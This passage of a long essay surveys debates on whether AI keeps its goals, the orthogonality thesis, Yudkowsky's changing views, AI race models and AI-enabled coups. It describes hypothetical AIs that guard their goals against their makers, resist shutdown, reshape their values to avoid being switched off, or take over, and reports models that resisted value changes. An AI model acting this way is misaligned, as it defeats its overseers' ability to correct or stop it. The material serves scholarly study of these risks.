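Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent might have a goal about the contents of its own goal system, such as wanting the number stored there to be zero. It might delete part of a goal that takes up a lot of memory and it never expects to use. Or it might adopt a new goal to influence others. Someone who sincerely wants revenge, even if taking it would harm him greatly, is less likely to be attacked if his enemies know this. Omohundro credited this last case to Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2010 paper.

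The last exception could matter a good deal in practice. Suppose an AI wants to make paperclips, and its makers can read its goals and will shut it down if it would harm people to make more. The AI may expect to make more paperclips by giving up its willingness to harm people than by keeping it and being shut down. If the change is genuine, the AI will remain harmless after it becomes too powerful for anyone to inspect. The makers would then have shaped its values after the start, through its concern for its original goal.

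A more general problem is that an AI can guard its goals only once it has settled what they are, and it may not settle on the ones its makers had in mind. Omohundro expects that people will first build systems whose goals are implicit in complicated code, and that these systems will later make their goals explicit so as to preserve them. He thinks they will also remove contradictions. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste its resources travelling in circles. It has to give up at least one of those preferences, and its other preferences may not determine which.

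Other critics deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) distinguishes choosing good means to an end from choosing ends for good reasons. Suppose an agent abandons its goal at noon. It does nothing to achieve that goal in the afternoon, but by then the goal is no longer its own. It never has a goal while failing to take the means that goal requires, so, according to the paper, it has not been irrational. In a discussion of the paper on the website LessWrong, a defender adds that an agent might have a moral reason not to turn itself into something that will do wrong. But people who say that agents will preserve their goals, whatever those goals are, cannot rely on such a reason.

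The paper may well be right about what rationality requires, but Omohundro's claim is only about how an AI will behave. If an AI chooses each action by predicting how many books will survive, it will predict that changing its goal means fewer books and choose something else, whether or not changing the goal would be irrational. The objection is stronger for an AI that works differently, such as one that follows rules about what to do now and makes no predictions about its later selves.

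In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what agents would tend to do if their basic desires were selected at random. He found a bias towards choices that preserve those desires, which makes such choices more likely but not certain. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments of this kind need an account of what it is to promote a goal. The strength of the bias presumably depends on the goal. An AI that wants only to fetch one cup of coffee this morning has little reason to guard that desire for a thousand years, while one that wants as many paperclips as possible always has a reason to guard its desire.

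### Intelligence without morality

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, treating intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, where a mind's position on one does not limit its position on the other. If any sufficiently intelligent mind instead had to start with good goals, goal preservation would matter less. Bostrom's examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi for ever. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI with goals like these than one with human values.

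The thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. He distinguishes this from full rationality with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the slightest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because even if Parfit is right, the man could still be excellent at planning how to get what he wants, and so be intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

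David Hume held that beliefs, including beliefs about what is good, cannot make anyone act without some desire, which would support the thesis. Bostrom does not want to depend on Hume, so he describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate people by themselves. An agent's existing desires might be strong enough to override those beliefs. An agent might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or someone might build a mind so alien that it has nothing much like beliefs or desires.

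Bostrom can therefore accept the first step of the 1998 argument, that moral questions have true answers. He denies that intelligence alone guarantees that a mind will discover those answers and act on them.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered whether greater intelligence might make AIs more moral. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right and rationality increases with intelligence, an explosion of intelligence should bring an explosion of morality. People would then find it harder to control the values of later AIs, but those values might be better than human ones. Chalmers gave several reasons this might not happen. Intelligence might increase without rationality, or Kant's idea of rationality might already include morality. Even if intelligence does limit which values a mind can have, it might not favour moral ones. Chalmers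 leaned towards David Hume's view that reason alone does not determine values, but said he could not be certain.

A blog post from Oxford University Press (2015) illustrates Hume's side by listing purposes for which people might build AI, such as fighting wars, trading shares, proving theorems and comforting lonely people. It would be surprising if machines built for such different purposes all came to have the same goals. The post adds that even if rational agents with conscious plans do converge, a machine might be extremely good at achieving its goals without being such an agent.

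The orthogonality thesis is easy to overuse. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible from the claim that people are likely to build one, and criticizes writers for conflating the two. Bostrom's arguments support the first claim. He says the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy.

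The orthogonality thesis also doesn't imply that a mind will keep its goals. Each point on Bostrom's graph represents the intelligence and goals of a possible mind at one moment, and the thesis leaves open whether a mind's goals change as it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom mentions an extreme case, in which an intelligent mind badly wants to be stupid and so does not remain intelligent for long. The makers' choices are decisive only if a superintelligence can have the goals they choose, which Bostrom argues it can, and keeps them as it becomes more intelligent, which Omohundro argues it would.

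### Can a mind examine a foolish goal and keep it?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon say that the usual argument for AI risk relies on two meanings of "intelligence". Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true if read in the right way, but the first is about general intelligence like that of humans, only greater, and the second is about skill at reaching a goal that somebody else has supplied. Because the premises use different meanings of "intelligence", the conclusion does not follow from them.

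Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program far more capable than any that exists. According to the usual argument, it can work out that it could win by bribing its opponent, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it apparently cannot work out that some goals are better than others, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why its thinking should stop there. To be dangerous, the program must already be able to look beyond the board and reconsider what is relevant, and people who can do that can also reconsider their goals.

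They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. The comparison helps their case less than it seems to, because the general who gives up a battle still wants to win the war. Omohundro and Bostrom both expect an AI to revise its intermediate aims constantly, but they doubt that it would revise its final aim.

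Understanding a moral idea is also different from caring about it. A superintelligent Go player that planned to bribe people would need to know which of them would find a bribe dishonourable, so it would have to understand honour quite well, but it could use that understanding merely to pick its targets. Müller and Cannon discuss this reply as the possibility of moral insight without moral motivation. They say that anyone who relies on it must defend it, since many philosophers think that really knowing what is right gives a person some motive to do it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed about the same point in 1998.

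Müller and Cannon do have one solid piece of evidence: humans sometimes examine their goals and change them, so a general intelligence can do this. But people start with many conflicting desires and only a vague idea of what they want most. Bostrom suggests that this vagueness may be why they often seem happy to let their values drift. Human behavior is therefore weak evidence about a mind that has a single clear goal and no other standard by which to judge it.

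If Müller and Cannon are right, values set at the start are less secure than Omohundro thought. The 1998 argument would still fail, because a mind can revise its goals without finding the true ones. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might accept them. They also say they could well be wrong and that the risk deserves investigation.

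### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

By March 2000, Yudkowsky already hoped that the makers of an AI could give it stable goals. Yudkowsky (2001) tried to work out how in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He kept part of his earlier argument against coercion, writing that methods that depend on an AI having limited intelligence or believing something false "will fail utterly in the long term". But he now took this as a reason to give the AI goals that would hold up however much it learned.

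He illustrated the idea with a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. An AI that also wanted fewer accidents could settle the matter by finding out the facts. Here, greater intelligence leads to the right answer, as Yudkowsky had expected in 1998, but only because the AI already cares about accidents.

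He also wanted an AI that could correct its makers. A perfect Friendly AI, he said, would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was. If somebody later wrote a better book with an entirely different philosophy, the AI would be wise enough to redesign itself to match. He no longer expected this wisdom to appear in every sufficiently intelligent mind, so the designers had to build an AI that was sensitive to what they meant, including their wish that it not depend too much on them.

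Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that such an AI should have the goal of working out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster", and were more the people we wished we were. In his example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks it holds the diamond, which is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B.

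For harder questions, the AI would have to imagine how people would think after learning more and talking with one another for a long time. Yudkowsky named three things that could go wrong with the result:

- **Spread** is unpredictability, as when a person's later wishes depend on chance.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Someone might refuse a banana if he had one and complain about its absence if he did not.
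- **Distance** measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed. It would weigh how strong and clear a wish was as well as how many people held it, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. It would leave people's options open where their future wishes depended on decisions they had not yet made. If the process proved too chaotic, the AI was supposed to stop safely and ask for help.

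The 1998 argument did not allow for this kind of shaping. The programmers would choose the "initial dynamic", the procedure from which everything else followed, without deciding in advance what the future would contain. The procedure could rewrite or replace itself if people's extrapolated wishes favoured that. But the outcome depended on starting it correctly. If the AI misread Fred or extrapolated him badly, it would pursue the wrong goal as competently as the right one.

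Yudkowsky (2008) gave his fullest account of the original error in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He wrote that he had thought of "should" as a pure essence of compellingness, which would bind any mind that discovered it. He had then assumed, without noticing, that whatever could compel any mind must be what humans mean by "right". Without that assumption, even an argument that persuaded every superintelligence might have nothing to do with what is good for people.

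He also rejected his old reason for ignoring the possibility that life is meaningless. He had assumed that every outcome in a meaningless world is worth zero, so the possibility of such a world can't affect a choice between actions. But a world in which every outcome is worth 100 can't affect the choice either. The calculation uses only differences between outcomes, whereas he had been treating value as a sort of substance that a superintelligence could detect. He blamed part of his haste on the fear of nanoweapons, which had made him think there was no time to wait for better definitions.

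By 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues had made goal preservation one of the main ideas of Friendly AI. They wrote that most goals should be stable if the AI can correctly predict the effects of its changes to itself. But they did not want its values to be frozen, because an AI built with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery, though most random changes to its values would be worse still. They compared human intelligence to the first molecule that could copy itself, which was crude but mattered historically because it came first. They thought the first self-improving AIs might have a similarly large effect on the civilisations that followed. Yudkowsky had thought in 1998 that initial conditions hardly mattered, but by 2010 the whole future seemed to depend on them.

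The starting values were also very hard to get right. In 2004 Yudkowsky warned that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. His later post *Magical Categories* explains why more examples may not solve the problem. In it, programmers show an AI pictures of smiles, frowns, cats and boats, and label each one as a smile or a non-smile. The AI then becomes superintelligent and meets things that were not in the pictures, perhaps including microscopic smiley faces. Seven new items can be labelled as smiles or non-smiles in 128 ways, all consistent with the original examples. Which labelling the AI adopts depends on how it generalises, and it may not generalise as people do.

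If Yudkowsky's later view is correct, people have much more influence than he thought in 1998 but are much less likely to use it well. An AI that ends up wanting smiley faces would protect that goal as strongly as it would have protected the one its makers intended.

### What language models show so far

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models keep to a goal when acting on their own over many steps. Each model received a goal in its opening instructions, then faced situations that pushed it towards competing goals. All the models drifted to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of words), even in the hardest test. Drift tended to increase as the record of earlier steps grew longer and the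 models became more inclined to repeat patterns in it.

This is very different from the fading that Yudkowsky predicted. The models seem to have lost track of their instructions and gone on doing what they had been doing. They did not find better reasons and revise their aims accordingly. Better models and better supporting software may reduce this kind of drift, and the models in the study are now well behind the best available.

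In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, without telling them what to prefer, and checked whether the answers fitted a single consistent ranking. Larger models were more consistent. Some of the rankings were disturbing, including cases in which a model valued AIs above humans even though its developers had tried to train it to behave well. Larger models were also less likely to accept big changes to their future values. The researchers then retrained one model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, including in new situations.

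Omohundro would expect this rise in consistency, since an agent needs fairly coherent goals before it can protect them. The unwanted preferences fit Yudkowsky's later warning that training may produce values other than the intended ones. But the preferences a model states about imaginary outcomes may not guide what it does when carrying out a task. The models also did not prevent retraining from changing their preferences. Outsiders can sometimes change a model's preferences too, as Nielsen's example of the retrained open model showed.

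Neither experiment tests what the two sides disagree about. The models' underlying network did not change during the first study, and people did all the redesigning in the second. Yudkowsky's 1998 prediction concerned minds that repeatedly rewrite themselves and pass some unknown level of intelligence. Below that level, he expected them to act on provisional goals. Omohundro's prediction concerns systems that understand themselves well enough to foresee what a change to their goals would do. Both predictions are compatible with a language model losing track of its instructions after working for a long time.

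## What can go wrong when someone tries to control the outcome

In 1998, Yudkowsky warned of one danger, an AI that goes insane because its makers force a goal on it. But people who try to control a Singularity might also cut corners to beat their rivals. They might succeed in controlling it and impose their own wishes on everyone else, or give an AI values that are almost right. A precaution against one of these dangers can make another worse.

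### Goals that need protection from the truth

Yudkowsky blamed Isaac Asimov for much of the problem. On 11 September 1998, he complained that Asimov's science fiction, in which three built-in laws keep robots obedient, had taught "everyone to think that AIs need coercions". Comic novels about robots that escape the laws only made readers want more restraints. He thought the restraints would drive an AI insane. The next day, he summed up his advice as "No damn coercions and no damn lies", along with checking the AI's reasoning about goals and making sure it knows it can be wrong.

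Yudkowsky (1999), in *Comparative AI disasters*, described how an imposed goal might fail. He imagined that he and Bostrom each built an AI to nearly the same design. Bostrom's AI starts with the goal of maximising joy and has no reasons for it. Yudkowsky's AI has provisional goals, supported by arguments it can check. Both have precautions such as "Don't harm humans", but only Yudkowsky's AI has the reasons for them. At first the two AIs make almost the same choices.

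Then each AI redesigns itself and finds a better way to make decisions than storing a list of goals. Yudkowsky's AI can restate its goals in the new system because it knows the arguments for them. If it fails to think ahead, it loses the goals and shuts down. Bostrom's AI may decide that its unexplained goal was just a by-product of the old design, and drop it. If other imposed commands still tell it to act, it will probably keep running, and may piece together new goals from whatever it happens to know. This is the dangerous failure, because the AI keeps acting after losing its safeguards. Yudkowsky had already described shutting down as "fail-safe" in December 1998.

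An AI that deletes its own goal of joy during a redesign is more believable than one driven mad by lies, but Omohundro (2008) offers a good reply, which is that an AI would protect its goals. An AI that wants joy would judge a redesign by how much joy it would produce, so it would be especially careful not to delete that goal. However, an early AI might delete the goal before it understands its own design well enough to protect it.

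Yudkowsky's advice also combines warnings against lying to an AI and imposing goals on it, which need not go together. The warning against lies is stronger. If a safeguard works only while the AI is unaware of its off switch, a more intelligent AI is more likely to defeat it by finding the switch. But a goal of maximising joy is not a false statement, so learning more about the world need not undermine it. To devastate the planet, an AI would also have to remain brilliant at engineering while its reasoning about goals broke down. That may be possible, but Yudkowsky did not explain why its engineering ability would survive.

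Yudkowsky also thought he might accept a scoured Earth if superintelligence followed, but he worried that the insane AI might then kill itself and leave nothing. Den Otter asked whether Yudkowsky would really be at peace with his own death as long as his "brainchild" lived.

Other messages suggest that he meant it. In December, Bostrom wanted to ensure that superintelligences would be kind to humans and let them upload. Yudkowsky replied that ensuring this would be as immoral as torturing children, presumably because it would put human wishes ahead of whatever turned out to be right. In March 1999, he could imagine that a "suboptimal humanity" might survive under some conditions, for example if killing people would scare other species away from their own Singularities.

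Yudkowsky's case against control partly depends on caring more about superintelligence than about people. He thought that if a sane superintelligence chose to exterminate humanity, it would probably be right, so he could refuse the 1% chance he gave imposed goals of working. Someone who mainly wants people to survive should take even that chance if the alternative is extermination.

### Racing to arrive first

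If the first team to build powerful AI can control the future, every team has a reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this race. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

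A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the cost when

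*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. At that level no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. More teams or more enmity mean less safety. If differences in capability matter more, so that *μ* is larger, teams gain less from taking risks.

If every team knows all the capabilities, the most capable team wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team. When enmity between teams is at its maximum, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead, so a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

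The table uses the paper's formulas with *μ* = 2, so the difference between the strongest and weakest possible teams counts twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
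| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous in this model. Teams that know nothing all choose the same level of caution, while a team that knows it is weak, or has a close rival, has more reason to take risks. Knowing nothing is always safest, but it can be safer for teams to know everything than for each to know only its own capability. For two teams with *μ* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.2, the risk is about 35% in the first case and 72% in the second. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With *μ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

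Den Otter and Yudkowsky would have had very different levels of enmity, *e*. Den Otter wanted to be there when superintelligence was born, "nothing less", so for him a rival's victory was close to a disaster. In 1998 Yudkowsky thought every sane superintelligence would reach the same truths, which would make *e* close to zero and give nobody a reason to cut safety to beat another AI project. The belief that people can control the future therefore helps create this danger, even if the belief is false.

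### Total tech wars

Hanson made a similar point in a November 2008 exchange, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He argued that people can describe any important new technology as a total war, in which they must win the race, share nothing and tolerate little dissent. Such a war exists whenever a substantial group believes it does. But most conflicts take place within systems of peace and property, where winners seldom do others much harm. Governments have also wasted a lot of money on technological races, partly because they overestimate the advantage of moving first.

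Yudkowsky replied that whether the winner takes everything depends on the technology. He described three possibilities:

- Progress is smooth enough that nobody dominates, even if competitors keep their discoveries secret.
- Progress is steeper, so one competitor will dominate unless they share what they learn.
- Progress contains cliffs. Even after sharing everything, one competitor makes a further discovery that lets it take over the world.

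He thought only the second case allowed self-fulfilling prophecies, and that AI probably belonged to the third. If an AI with no concern for people were the only one with nanotechnology, it might get 10 units of what it wanted by trading and 1,000 by taking over the universe, so it would take over.

Hanson wanted much better evidence that AI was so unlike earlier technologies. He also thought announcing a plan for one's AI to take over the world sounded like declaring total war on everyone else. If AIs could not take over so easily, such announcements might start a serious and needless conflict. Yudkowsky objected that he had not stabbed anyone and was happy to cooperate with the world whenever he went to the supermarket. His peaceful behavior now does not answer Hanson's worry, because rivals respond to what they expect a project to do later.

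Yudkowsky proposed a better answer, which was to give an AI the goal of working out what humanity would want. Projects that would all consult humanity in this way have less to fight about than projects that plan to impose libertarianism or social democracy. In the racing model this would lower *e*, provided the rivals believed one another.

The two also disagreed about whether a singleton would be good. Yudkowsky found a future without one "obviously abhorrent", because countless independent powers would waste resources on defence and nobody could stop a sadist from torturing captive minds in a distant star system. Hanson did not rule out a good singleton, but he feared the war that might be needed to create one. States could fear such a war too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could create pressure to automate nuclear weapons decisions, and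 that fear of being overtaken could be severely destabilising. A race might therefore end in war before anyone built a superintelligence.

### Does fear of disaster slow the racers down?

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that the race in the 2013 model is static, so the teams cannot watch one another and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change their speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, and once the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, both firms always racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader has reason to pause until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either pattern can last.

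Information has the opposite effect here from the one it has in the one-shot race, where a team can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. Over time, a rival can also use it to respond to cheating. If firms can hide their progress for a while, one can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pausing harder to sustain.

This is the best reply to the racing argument, but it depends on the firms earning profits continuously and on neither being able to put the other out of business forever. If the winner could control the future, a firm that paused would risk losing much more.

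Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much such a prize matters. In his scenario, three companies race from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the pace that was best for all three companies, it would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4%. Companies race partly because each bears only a share of the danger it creates, and partly because the first to arrive wins more of the market. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in risk to the contest for the market, averaging the results of removing the two causes in either order. But he took the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from another group's scenario, and he fitted the strength of the contest to match the assumed speed.

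*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such races. Pairs of players chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also raised a player's chance of a setback on winning, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference.

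The clearest pattern in a later exploratory analysis was that people tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent did. Those who were behind also took more risks, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Only the player who took the risk could suffer the setback, so the experiment shows how rivalry can encourage recklessness but doesn't test whether a shared danger would restrain it.

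### When control works for the wrong people

If someone wins the race and the AI does exactly what it is told, the winner avoids the failures Yudkowsky feared, but everyone else now depends on the winner. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country. They are mainly concerned with systems that are better than the top human experts at skills such as planning, weapons development and hacking. In the report's summary, Forethought names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try, even in established democracies.

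The reasoning begins with a weakness of present dictators. As the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* points out, they need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. AI could remove this check in three ways:

- Leaders could replace people with AIs that are loyal only to them.
- Someone could build secret loyalties into AIs that other people use and trust, including military ones.
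- A few officials could keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup.

Davidson and colleagues propose rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and access for several independent groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider. These measures would help only if they were in place before anyone had enough power to ignore them. They can be combined with the advice drawn from the racing model to merge competing teams, since several groups can supervise one project. But a merged project controlled by a single person or group would be better placed to seize power, even though it would be less likely to skimp on safety.

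A LessWrong commenter on the report *AI-enabled coups* argued that human coups would make it easier for AIs to take power for themselves, because people who attempt a coup with AIs have to trust them and cannot easily use other people to keep them under control. On this view, the plotters might do most of the work of seizing power for an AI with its own aims.

The Extropians had already discussed how to keep power from the wrong people. In March 1999 Michael Lorrey suggested giving lie detector tests to the first people to upload themselves and having them take something like an oath of office. Den Otter replied that this would catch only bad liars and openly unstable people, and that rich candidates could bribe the examiners. He also asked who decides what is ethical, and warned that even the most benevolent person might turn genocidal after becoming superintelligent. He still preferred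 his plan for simultaneous uploading, though he had no idea what would happen afterward.

Preventing dangerous technology could also put enormous power in a few hands. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People have so far drawn mostly beneficial balls and some mixed ones, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless they change how the world is governed. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population.

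The world now has little power to stop individuals before they act, and no reliable way to solve serious global problems when countries disagree. There are also enough people with unusual motives that somebody might use a technology capable of destroying civilization, even if doing so would badly harm them too. To protect such a world, governments might need extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He recognises that a tyrant could abuse such a system, but thinks nobody can be confident that the world isn't vulnerable in this way.

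Suppose the risk of extinction over a century is 18%, as in the earlier illustration, and surveillance would cut it to 1.8%. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, the surveillance is worth having only if it adds less than about 16 percentage points to the chance of such a tyranny. That threshold is higher for people who think tyranny is less bad than extinction. It also depends on the danger being real. If there are no black balls, a world government would have taken on this power for much less benefit.

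### Almost the right values

The near-miss argument is that an AI that cares about people in slightly the wrong way might keep them alive in misery. An AI with no interest in people might kill everyone, but it would have no reason to keep anyone alive to suffer. Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument in December 1998, when he warned Bostrom about an AI that values human survival but defines "human" too rigidly. In his scenario, which he wrote was worse than a quick death, the AI keeps people alive for trillions of years and forbids them even to relieve their own boredom, so they scream endlessly.

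Improving an AI's values can therefore make the result worse. Teaching it to preserve people helps only if it also understands what makes their lives worth living. Suppose that careless makers have a 5% chance of a good future and a 95% chance of extinction. Careful makers have a 30% chance of a good future, a 5% chance of a future full of suffering, and a 65% chance of extinction. If extinction counts as 0 and a good future as 1, the extra care is worthwhile unless the future of suffering is worse than −5. Someone who gives great weight to extreme suffering might well rate it below −5, and could reasonably prefer the careless makers.

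The 5% chance of suffering is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure. Most errors wouldn't cause this suffering, because the AI would have to be right that people should exist, wrong about their welfare, and unwilling to correct its mistake when they complain. The makers could reduce the danger by letting people refuse to be kept alive, or by designing the AI to stop when its instructions lead to a result they plainly did not intend. Yudkowsky's example is a strong argument against making survival an absolute rule, but a weaker one against giving an AI any values at all.

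Extreme suffering also remains a danger if nobody tries to control the future. In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined a sadist who holds minds captive. That could happen without any mistake in a benevolent design, if nobody could stop him.

### If nobody tries

People who decline to control a Singularity leave others to set its initial conditions. Even builders who follow Yudkowsky's advice to let an AI make up its own mind must decide how it will reason, what provisional goals it will have and when it should shut down.

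This argument for joining is a good reply to someone who thinks that doing nothing is automatically safe, but every competitor in a race can make it. In the racing model, staying out sometimes does more good than joining. Suppose five teams compete with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 0.5, and none knows its own capability. Each has an expected payoff of 0.48, after allowing for the 20% risk of disaster. If one team publicly withdraws, the other four choose full safety, and the team that left gets 0.50 from a rival's success. With *e* = 1, it gets nothing by leaving and 0.08 by staying, so it stays. The argument for joining is therefore strongest for the teams most opposed to a rival winning, which also make the race most dangerous.

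In March 1999, Yudkowsky worried that mature superintelligences might turn out to be sensitive to their initial conditions, but he worried more that an enhanced human or early AI might run amok first. If a superintelligence's starting values fade, the danger lies mainly in the early period and in the damage done by failed attempts at control. But if those values last, a mistake at the start could persist for as long as the superintelligence exists.

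The following figures are invented. They give the chance of a good future for people and show how the choice depends on whether a superintelligence keeps its starting values. I assume that a superintelligence that outgrows those values treats people well half the time, and that a failed attempt to coerce it ruins half of those good outcomes.

| | Careful makers impose goals | They leave the start to careless others |
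|---|---|---|
| Starting values persist | 30% | 5% |
| Starting values fade | 25% | 50% |

With these numbers, imposing goals is better if there is more than a 50% chance that starting values persist. In 1998 Yudkowsky put that chance below 1%, so his advice to leave the AI alone made sense on his own assumptions. But if superintelligences that outgrow their values always kill people, both figures in the bottom row become zero, and imposing goals is better no matter how unlikely those goals are to last.

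Yudkowsky later found a way to avoid most of the trade-off. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000), he proposed giving an AI goals that it would follow "for lack of anything better to do", without forcing it to keep them. If all superintelligences reach the same ultimate goals, the AI will drop the goals it was given without any harm, so careful makers lose nothing by trying. If they don't, the AI may keep those goals. The 25% in the table becomes 50%, and careful makers do at least as well as careless ones in both rows.

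The other dangers remain. If starting values persist and there is a 5% chance of a future full of suffering, anyone who rates that future below −5 should still reject the 30% chance of a good one. Racing could also reduce that 30%. If five hostile teams have a 60% chance of causing a disaster before any careful design can be used, the chance of a good future falls to 12%. That is still better than 5%, but in the racing model any AI that avoids a disaster counts as a success, no matter whom it obeys.

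## Whether the process can be slowed or refused

The dangers of trying to control a Singularity would matter less if people could slow it down or decline to build a superintelligence. In December 1998 Yudkowsky told Bostrom that people could do neither. He compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck heading towards them, and wrote that nobody could stop it and that people might get run over trying to slow it down.

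Bostrom had suggested taking as many precautions as time allowed. Yudkowsky answered that delay always makes things worse, though how much worse depends on the circumstances. He saw a Singularity as a gain in intelligence, and could not imagine a case where, with the world at stake, it would be better to be stupid than smart. This assumes that a superintelligence would use its intelligence well, which he later stopped taking for granted. His separate claim that nobody can stop a Singularity could be true even if it is going to kill everyone.

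### What "inevitable" can mean

A Singularity is physically avoidable, unlike the aging of the Sun, because it depends on chip factories, power stations and many people who could do other work. AI research would soon stop if everyone involved stopped working.

Competition makes other events unavoidable. Everyone acting together could prevent them, but each party does better by going ahead. Vinge was mostly making this kind of argument when he said that a ban would only hand the technology to somebody else.

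People also call something inevitable when they merely expect it. A forecaster who gives superintelligence a 90% chance of arriving by 2050 is partly predicting how companies and governments will behave, and no law of nature requires them to behave that way.

Yudkowsky's argument for the truck was about people rather than physical forces. He thought somebody in any large group will take the dangerous step. A simple game shows how competition could make the outcome certain. Two countries each decide whether to build a superintelligence or refrain. The numbers are invented and represent how good each result is for the country choosing.

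| | The rival refrains | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 4 | 0 |
| Build | 5 | 1 |

Each country does better by building, getting 5 instead of 4 if its rival refrains and 1 instead of 0 if its rival builds. Both therefore build and get 1 each, although they would get 4 each if both refrained. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the racing model, somebody always builds and the teams choose only how careful to be, but here both countries could refrain if something changed the payoffs. Most of the disagreement about stopping AI is over whether anything can change them.

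### Prohibit, allow or regulate

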